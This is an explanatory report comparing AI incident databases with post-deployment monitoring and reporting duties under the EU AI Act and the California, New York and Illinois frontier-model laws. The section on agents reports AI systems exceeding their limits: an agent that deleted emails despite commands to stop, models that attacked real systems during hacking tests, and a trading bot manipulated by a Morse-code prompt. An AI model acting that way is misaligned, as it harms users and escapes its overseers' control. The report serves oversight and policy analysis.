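# Which AI failures fall outside post-deployment monitoring and reporting duties

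## What kinds of failure do AI incident records contain?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm to people, property or the environment or, under some definitions, nearly does so. Recent examples include a robotaxi that drove onto a flooded road in Texas and a cloned voice that made a mother in California believe kidnappers had her daughter. No authority keeps a full list of such events. Most of what the public knows about them comes from a few collections that editors, researchers and one international organisation compile from the news. Separately, the European Union and several American states have begun to require some companies to monitor their AI systems in use and report serious problems to an authority. Nobody designed the collections and the laws to match, and many of the events in the collections fall under no such duty.

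Collecting failures to learn from them is a practice that comes from aviation, where investigators study incidents that hurt nobody as well as accidents that hurt people. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which is modeled on air safety practice.

### How the three main collections work

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit archive that opened in November 2020. Anyone may send it a news article, a court filing or a social media post. An editor decides whether the source describes a new event. New events get a number and a short summary, while sources about events already on file are added to the existing record. A record may therefore rest on a single article or on 45. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions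 by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across while reading the news.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets fairly loose criteria for including an incident. There must be a specific event, and the harm must be more than routine inconvenience and probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Accidents, negligence and crimes all qualify. Editors do not try to establish who is right, so the entry titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

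The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process. A service named Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model removes groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then repeat both steps on the individual articles, and the group gets the most common label. For four days, the monitor adds further articles about the same event to its entry. Articles published later are likely to appear as a separate event.

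AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the widest scope. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), its editors choose entries by hand and include controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The three collections differ greatly in size. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 1,200 entries from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD. The OECD's total is larger partly because it includes duplicates and general articles. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections, excluding OECD entries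 that involved no actual harm, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds of those appear only in the OECD's monitor, so even allowing for leftover duplicates, the hand-built collections miss many incidents that the press has covered.

### What counts as an incident, and what nearly counts

The collections differ most over near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

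| Collection | What counts as an incident | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An event in which an AI system played a role in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment | Count as incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
| OECD monitor | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Go into a separate class, "hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident |
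| AIAAIC | A sudden event that has become public, amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and does or could cause harm | Count as incidents, since potential harm is enough |

The AIAAIC wording comes from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares all three. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD found that laws and databases disagreed on whether a near miss qualifies. The triggers that require a company to report, such as the "serious incident" of the EU AI Act and the "critical safety incident" of several American state laws, are narrower than any definition in the table.

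AIID can count an event as a near harm when outside intervention prevents the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. This is a near harm because it took luck and a person to prevent an injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually stays out of the database because the safeguard worked. It is also a near harm when a bank clerk stops a customer from wiring money to a voice-cloning scammer. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on is normally just a product error.

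The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* does not always follow the OECD's own distinction between incidents and hazards. In November 2026, a self-driving vehicle run by Grab nearly hit a schoolgirl at a crossing in Singapore, and a safety operator had to step in. Nobody was hurt, so the event was a hazard by the OECD's definitions. The monitor's entry still classes it as an incident, with a machine-written explanation that the risk was "real and direct". One error does not discredit the monitor, but anyone who uses its incident total as a count of actual harms should expect it to include some near misses.

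### Monitoring, reporting and two kinds of gap

Monitoring and reporting are separate jobs. Sidhu and colleagues describe monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Lawyers call this post-market monitoring when the provider keeps collecting and analysing the data after the system is on sale or in use. For a chatbot, this might mean software that screens conversations as they happen, slower and more careful checks on the ones it flags, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Reporting means telling a public authority about a specific event, usually within a deadline. A company that monitors closely but reports nothing keeps what it learned in its own files.

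The terms "monitor" and "report" can be misleading here. The OECD's "monitor" tracks newspaper stories rather than the AI systems themselves. An AIID "report" is usually a news article, which no company had a duty to file.

The EU AI Act distinguishes between two kinds of parties that can carry duties, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, such as an employer, a hospital or a police force, uses an AI system in its own work. Somebody who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer under the Act. AIID uses "deployer" much more broadly, for anyone who operated or intentionally used the system in the event. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a case in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta, and AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers. The deployer column in AIID therefore cannot be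 used as a list of organisations with legal obligations.

An event can go unreported because no duty required anyone to monitor or report it, which is a coverage gap, or because a duty covered it but nobody monitored or reported it as required, which is a compliance gap. Suppose a law requires the maker of hospital triage software to tell a health regulator within fifteen days whenever the software contributes to serious harm to a patient, and requires nothing else. One night the software ranks two people with heart attacks as low priority. A nurse notices the first and moves him to the front of the queue, and he recovers fully. Nobody notices the second, who suffers permanent heart damage. The first patient's case is a coverage gap because he suffered no serious harm, so the law didn't require a report. The law does cover the second patient's injury, so if the maker learns of it and doesn't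 report it, that is a compliance gap.

The law would have to be widened to cover the first event, whereas it already covers the second and needs to be enforced. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because the regulator's files contain neither.

### What 148 entries describe

AIID's editors publish a summary of new entries every three months. They added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts into ten groups. The table compares these with the 109 entries in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026. The groups differ slightly, as the earlier summary has separate groups for agents and cybersecurity, which the later one combines, and a small group for gambling and profiling where the later one has economic harms. Nearly every example below is an allegation or a press report.

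| Group | May–July | Feb–April | One entry from May–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 22 | A deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, featured in a cryptocurrency scam that targeted an Ontario senior and took nearly $1 million |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 | 16 | Accounts with links to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy |
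| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 10 | The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors |
| Physical systems | 18 | 7 | A Waymo robotaxi entered a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it away |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 | 11 | Two men in Galicia, Spain, made and distributed sexual images of 22 women |
| Other synthetic media and privacy | 12 | 12 | A fake image misled South Korean authorities who were searching for an escaped wolf |
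| Chatbot harms | 11 | 9 | ChatGPT discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a pulmonary embolism |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 12 | A trading bot with links to the chatbot Grok transferred $200,000 in tokens after a prompt in Morse code |
| Public sector and civil rights | 8 | 7 | Florida police arrested a commercial crabber after a false facial recognition match |
| Economic harms | 5 | 3 | Hiring tools from the company Eightfold secretly scored job applicants |

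Scams, influence operations and synthetic sexual images make up 64 of the 148 entries, or 43%. In nearly all of them, a person used AI on purpose to deceive or abuse somebody. The few exceptions include an entry in which Grok wrongly labelled an authentic video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. In most of the 64 entries, nothing malfunctioned. The voice cloner or image generator did what its user asked, and its maker may have seen no sign of a problem.

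Most of the 19 entries about formal records involve mistakes. In the typical case, a lawyer files a brief citing judgments that do not exist. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly did this in two extradition appeals, and a company law tribunal in India reportedly relied on invented precedents in a ruling. South Africa's interior ministry published a white paper with fictitious references. These failures cause no physical injury, but they make court files and policy documents less reliable, and that harm is hard to measure.

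Of the 18 physical cases, 11 concern robotaxis, and seven of those involve Waymo. The others include a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke and a Google earthquake alert system that failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023.

A smaller group of incidents involves agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own in software, accounts or networks. One agent tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI alignment director despite her commands to stop. In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was meant to be a test of their hacking skills. Cases have continued since the batch closed. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page lists a similar event from the end of July, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real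 company whose web domain matched a fictional target and took credentials and data from it. In four runs, the model carried on after recognising that the target was probably real. Other later entries describe an OpenAI agent that deleted most of the files in a startup founder's home directory, and agents operated by a safety-testing firm that impersonated staff at the research organisation Epoch AI.

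The amount of harm varies widely from one entry to another. The same batch has one entry for a deadly American strike on a primary school in Iran, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part, and one for a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another single entry covers more than 8,000 users wrongly banned by automated moderation on the chat platform Discord.

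### Why the counts are not frequencies

The collections are growing quickly. Going by the numbering in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), AIID added 101 entries between August and October 2025. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for November to January gives 108 for the next three months, and the two batches after that added 109 and 148. By late November 2026 the numbering had reached at least 1836, about 218 past the end of the July batch in under four months. The OECD's monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026 and about 18,857 in early November. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, so the growth in these counts may not mean that AI is failing more often.

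A rising incident count can have three causes, according to Mengesha and colleagues: people report more of the harm, people use AI more, or each use has become more dangerous. Their example is conversations in which American users bring up suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. AIID entries that matched their definition of a bad response rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. They then estimated the true number of bad conversations by scaling up OpenAI's figures to all American chatbot users. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and had published how often its models answered such users badly. The result was roughly 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while all conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled from about 4 million to 12 million. So the total harm grew, but the risk in any one conversation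 fell by nearly half. The estimate depends heavily on one company's figures, and Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in it as medium. Even if it is off by a factor of ten, readers can learn almost nothing about the scale of the harm from a dozen entries.

Mengesha and colleagues count six filters that an event must pass to enter a database. Somebody must be able to detect the harm, and must recognise AI as a cause. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the events that reached it, which is an invented figure, one event in 64 would be recorded. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user passes easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in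 a country where few people speak English. The model harms people, but no victim can afford a lawsuit, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having named the problem. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which scores AIID's entries for severity, also misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs.

Language and the editors' own curiosity also shape the record. In spring 2026 Atherton noticed reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, searched the local press, and worked backwards in time to see what else the international media had missed. Fourteen of the 25 influence entries in the table above concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Without that search, the group would have had 11 entries and ranked joint sixth instead of second. Atherton warns against reading the clusters as a measure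 of how often harm occurs, and says the robotaxi cluster also partly reflects what editors happened to be working through. That probably explains some of the jump in physical systems from 7 entries to 18. The dates of a batch also don't show when its events took place. Fewer than half of the 148 happened between May and July 2026, and one of them, a wrongful arrest in Maryland, happened in 2021.

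This suggests that a similar search in almost any other small country would turn up a similar collection of cases, not that the search in Kosovo was a mistake.

The hardest events to find are those that a company notices and fixes without telling anyone. In September 2026 Axios reported that incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and other AI companies ran to tens of thousands, most with no known real-world harm, according to Marcus (2026), *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. A few days earlier, the newest entry on the AI Incident Database (AIID) page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was number 1697, counting every kind of event since the archive opened. Many of the agent incidents might well have failed AIID's test for near harm, but outsiders had no way to check. Some incidents become public when a company chooses to disclose them. That month OpenAI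 disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour by its models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Such disclosures are rare. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them.

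## What does the EU AI Act require after deployment?

Under the EU AI Act, companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems must monitor them once they are in use and report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. As of December 2026, only the model developers' duty applies, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

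To see how the high-risk duties apply, suppose a French company launches a tool in January 2028 that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and a German supermarket chain uses it to choose store managers. The French company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Such products include lifts and medical devices. A system is also high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and state benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if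 its system only does a minor preparatory task, unless the system profiles people, as a tool that scores applicants does.

Whether an AI system is classed as high-risk depends on its provider's intended use, so a general chatbot, image generator or voice cloner is normally not high-risk, no matter how much harm someone does with it.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor operates them. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, the exclusion does not cover the police's use of it.

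Articles 72 and 73, the Act's monitoring and reporting rules, do not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and ships because these have their own safety laws. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery into the same group. An AI safety system in an industrial robot will therefore come under machinery law, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add counterparts of the two articles to that law.

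### What a provider must collect

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data, which may come from deployers or other sources, must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Police forces don't have to hand over sensitive operational data.

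The French company might ask its customers for shortlisting rates by sex and age, count how often recruiters overrule the ranking, and run a fixed set of test CVs after every update. The Act requires a written monitoring plan but leaves most of its content to the company, and it prescribes none of these checks.

The Commission was originally going to set a template for the monitoring plan in a binding act. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. According to its recitals, the change gives providers room to fit the monitoring to their own organisation. The change will probably also make it harder for an authority to show that a thin plan breaks the law.

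Weak monitoring also affects reporting, because the reporting deadlines run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. If the French company never compares shortlisting rates, it may never find anything to report. It would then have breached Article 72 rather than Article 73, and an outsider would find that breach much harder to spot.

### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

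- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance explaining the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and took comments until 7 November. No final version appears to have followed. Latvia's central bank still lists the document as a draft on a page that already reflects the 2026 amendments (Latvijas Banka, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*). The draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is unfinished, with bracketed dots in place of some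 examples, but it is still the best available evidence of how the Commission reads the definition.

Under the draft, almost any fault can count as a serious incident if it leads to one of the four harms. The fault could be a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or a temporary outage.

Under the draft, an AI system causes harm **directly or indirectly** if the harm would probably not have happened without the fault in the system. The system need not be the only cause. If it misreads a scan, and a doctor relies on it and gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly caused the injury. The same reasoning applies in the draft to a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, when the employer considers only candidates who pass the AI's first check. So the tool can be the cause even if the supermarket chain's staff make every final hiring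 decision.

The Commission would, however, count only cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It would leave out incidents caused by unexpected user errors. This could exclude many failures, because many involve both a wrong output and a person who should have caught it, and the provider, who usually files the report, has an interest in blaming that person.

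**Death or serious harm to health.** The draft takes much of its list of serious harms from the rules for medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, hospitalization or a longer hospital stay than planned, and treatment to prevent such impairment. Psychological illness counts if it keeps a person from significant activities, including ordinary daily functioning.

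**Disruption of critical infrastructure.** The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The draft gives extreme examples, such as a power substation that would take years to replace, a lost satellite, and patient records or financial transactions that nobody can reliably restore. A failure that blacks out a city for a day would normally not qualify, although it could count under the first heading if somebody died. Companies that cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

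**Infringement of fundamental rights.** The Act does not require the infringement to be serious, but the draft limits the duty to significant interference with rights on a large scale. For a CV-screening tool, this category matters most because rejection usually does not harm an applicant's health or property.

**Serious harm to property or the environment.** Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price, or €2,000 for a delivery robot that cost €40,000. The draft also mentions cultural value, people's livelihoods and how permanent the damage is. These criteria suit physical objects, and it is unclear whether a purely financial loss would count. For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing EU laws on damage to habitats, water, soil and air.

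All four headings describe harm that has already happened, so a near miss is not a serious incident, however bad the result could have been. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that this is odd in a law otherwise built around risk, which is about what might happen. If the French company's tool ranks every applicant over 50 last, but a recruiter notices before anyone has been rejected, Article 73 requires no report. Other parts of the Act may still require the companies to warn an authority about the risk.

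### Who reports to whom, and how fast

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider to report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. This authority is the national body that polices products on sale. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

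The limit drops to 10 days if someone dies, and the provider must report even if it only suspects that the system caused the death. The limit is two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The European Commission would apply the two-day limit to a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first.

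Under the Omnibus, companies send some reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority. These mainly concern systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening tool based on one of its GPT models, it would report to the AI Office. The French company would do so only if it had also developed the model its tool uses.

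### What deployers must do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, and monitor the system's operation. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months and pass relevant information to the provider.

If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the article also requires it to inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and to stop using the system. This duty applies even if nobody has been harmed, so it could cover the recruiter who noticed in time how the system ranked applicants over 50. Article 20 places a similar duty on a provider that learns of such a risk. The Act therefore covers some near misses, but only those that reveal a continuing risk, and without the fixed deadlines of Article 73.

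If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

Suppose that on Monday 6 March 2028 a personnel manager at the supermarket chain compares the applications with the shortlists and finds that the tool has rejected nearly everyone with a Turkish or Arabic name. Suppose also that the numbers are large enough for a serious incident. The chain must tell the French company by Tuesday and then inform the German authority.

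The company has to investigate whether the tool caused the rejections and report to the same authority. Its deadline is either 21 or 22 March, because Article 73 counts the 15 days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, whereas the draft guidance mentions only the provider. The two readings differ by only one day here, but they would differ by a month if the chain had waited a month to tell the company. If the tool has done the same to applicants in Spain and Poland, the case could be a widespread infringement, and the company would have only two days to report.

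The company must inform the authority before making any change to the tool that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Under the draft, such changes include overwriting training data and altering log files. The company also has to answer the authority's questions within 24 hours. The German authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. It must inform the public bodies that enforce equality law and immediately notify the Commission. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the rejected applicants or the public.

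If the company never reports, the penalty depends partly on who supervises it. The Act's main list of finable offences includes the deployer's duties under Article 26 but not Articles 72 and 73, which leaves much to national law. Where the AI Office is the supervisor, the Omnibus allows fines for infringing any applicable provision of the Act, listed or not.

### When another law already requires a report

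Article 73 requires less reporting where EU lawmakers thought companies would otherwise have to report the same event twice. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Injuries to patients are reported to the authorities under medical-device law instead.

A similar exception covers Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission's draft applies it to banks and other financial firms, which already report major computer failures. A bank whose credit-scoring system rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods would still have to report this under the AI Act, because the financial rules do not cover discrimination.

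The draft also applies the exception to AI that manages roads, water, gas, heating, electricity or digital infrastructure, since operators in these sectors already report disruptions under EU laws on critical services and cybersecurity. Most of the duty to report infrastructure disruptions would therefore not apply to the systems it is most relevant to. If an AI system irreversibly damaged a substation, its provider would not have to report the disruption itself under the AI Act, but would have to report discrimination if the system cut power to poor districts before others.

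This reading seems to go further than the law. Article 73(9) relieves only providers that are themselves subject to equivalent duties, and the company that writes software for a power grid is often not the company that runs the grid. The draft also seems inconsistent, which a final version would have to resolve. An earlier passage describes cases in which a provider should treat a disruption already reported under the cybersecurity law as a serious incident under the AI Act too.

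Other products under Annex I, such as lifts and toys, do not get this relief, so their makers may have to report the same event under two laws. Recruitment software has no equivalent sector regime, so the French company must still report all four kinds of harm.

### What developers of general-purpose models must report

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, whether or not they are put to a high-risk use. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

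The article sets no deadline in days for reporting, and it uses the term "serious incident" for models although the Act defines the term only for AI systems. The European Commission acknowledges the second problem in its draft guidance and refers providers to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, and providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

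The Code sets the missing deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for an infringement of rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. These deadlines match those in Article 73. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A signatory need not be certain that its model caused the incident. For infrastructure disruptions, reasonable suspicion is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

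After the first report, signatories send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports should cover the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective actions. The Commission has a template for reports about these models, separate from the one that accompanies its draft guidance on high-risk systems.

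A model developer often cannot see what happens in products that other companies build on its model. The Code therefore asks signatories to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users, other developers and third parties a clear way to report problems. If the French company had built its CV tool on a large model from another firm, that firm might learn of the discrimination from a newspaper and have to file its own report under Article 55. An entry in a public collection such as the AI Incident Database can also lead to an official report, but only if the developer checks the collection.

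The duties also start earlier than those for high-risk systems. Signatories must track and report incidents throughout the model's life, including before release, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. This matters because dangerous failures can happen during a company's own testing.

A developer that doesn't sign the Code is still bound by Article 55, but no text sets a reporting deadline in days for it. Signing gives a developer less legal protection than following an official European technical standard, which would create a presumption of compliance. The Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

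### What is in force in December 2026

| Duty | Whom it binds | Formal start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72, monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Binds nobody yet |
| Article 73, reporting | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Binds nobody yet |
| Article 26, use and warnings | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products | Not in force |
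| Article 55, reporting | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | In force |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI told the AI Office about its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

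The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules less than a week before they were due to take effect. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's timeline instead gives 29 May as the adoption date.

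Sources also disagree about when the reporting duty starts. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the technical requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers, including Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their dates. However, Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty.

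Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply yet. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that go on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. That includes every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. If a CV-screening tool discriminates against thousands of Europeans this month, Article 73 does not require its provider to report this. For now this is a coverage gap, even though the Act contains a rule written for such cases.

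The main official reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament. Member states were also slow to set up their national authorities. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay mostly gives Brussels more time without fixing the underlying problems. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

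Many systems will stay outside the rules for years because the exemption in Article 111(2) covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. According to the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold a single copy before the deadline can go on selling the same design without any new obligations. The exemption has a fixed end date, 2 August 2030, only for systems for public authorities. For other systems, it ends only if the design changes significantly. A provider that replaces the model inside its product will probably come under the Act, while one that leaves an ageing model in place may not.

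The French company in the example launched its tool in January 2028, so it had to report within 15 days. If it had sold the first copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, neither company would have had to report under the Act, even if the supermarket chain had made the same discovery in March 2028.

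## Which other laws require AI failures to be reported?

No American federal law requires AI developers in general to report failures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful models to report only extreme events. Laws in other fields, such as road safety and data protection, require reports of some other failures, but only when an AI system causes a kind of harm those laws already cover, such as a car crash or a leaked file.

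### What the three state laws count as a critical safety incident

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

All three laws apply to frontier models, meaning general AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same list:

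- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

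A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

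Few of the large harms that people now cause with AI would meet this test. If fraudsters used a chatbot to steal $2 billion from thousands of pensioners, the fraud would probably not qualify, because people ran it and each theft could be a separate incident.

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent built on a frontier model escapes its developer's control and disables a hospital's ventilators. The developer must report the event as a loss of control if a patient dies, but normally doesn't have to if nurses keep every patient alive by ventilating them by hand, even if the repairs cost the hospital $20 million. The developer could also dispute whether it had lost control, because none of the three laws defines "loss of control".

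SB 53 also doesn't require the theft of a model's weights to be reported unless someone gets hurt. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report the same theft. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a wider definition that includes thefts of weights that damage property, but the reporting duty doesn't use it.

Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm, and a case must meet every part of the definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company often cannot know whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until someone investigates. They doubt that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face met all the conditions. They also argue that if a law mostly requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage, governments will learn little from it that they would not learn from the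 news. This is a fair criticism of SB 53 because, according to its opening findings, one purpose of incident reporting is to monitor AI's effects after deployment.

### Who reports, how fast and in how much detail

The duty falls on anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A hospital or bank that only uses such a model has no duty under these laws, although any member of the public may send in a report.

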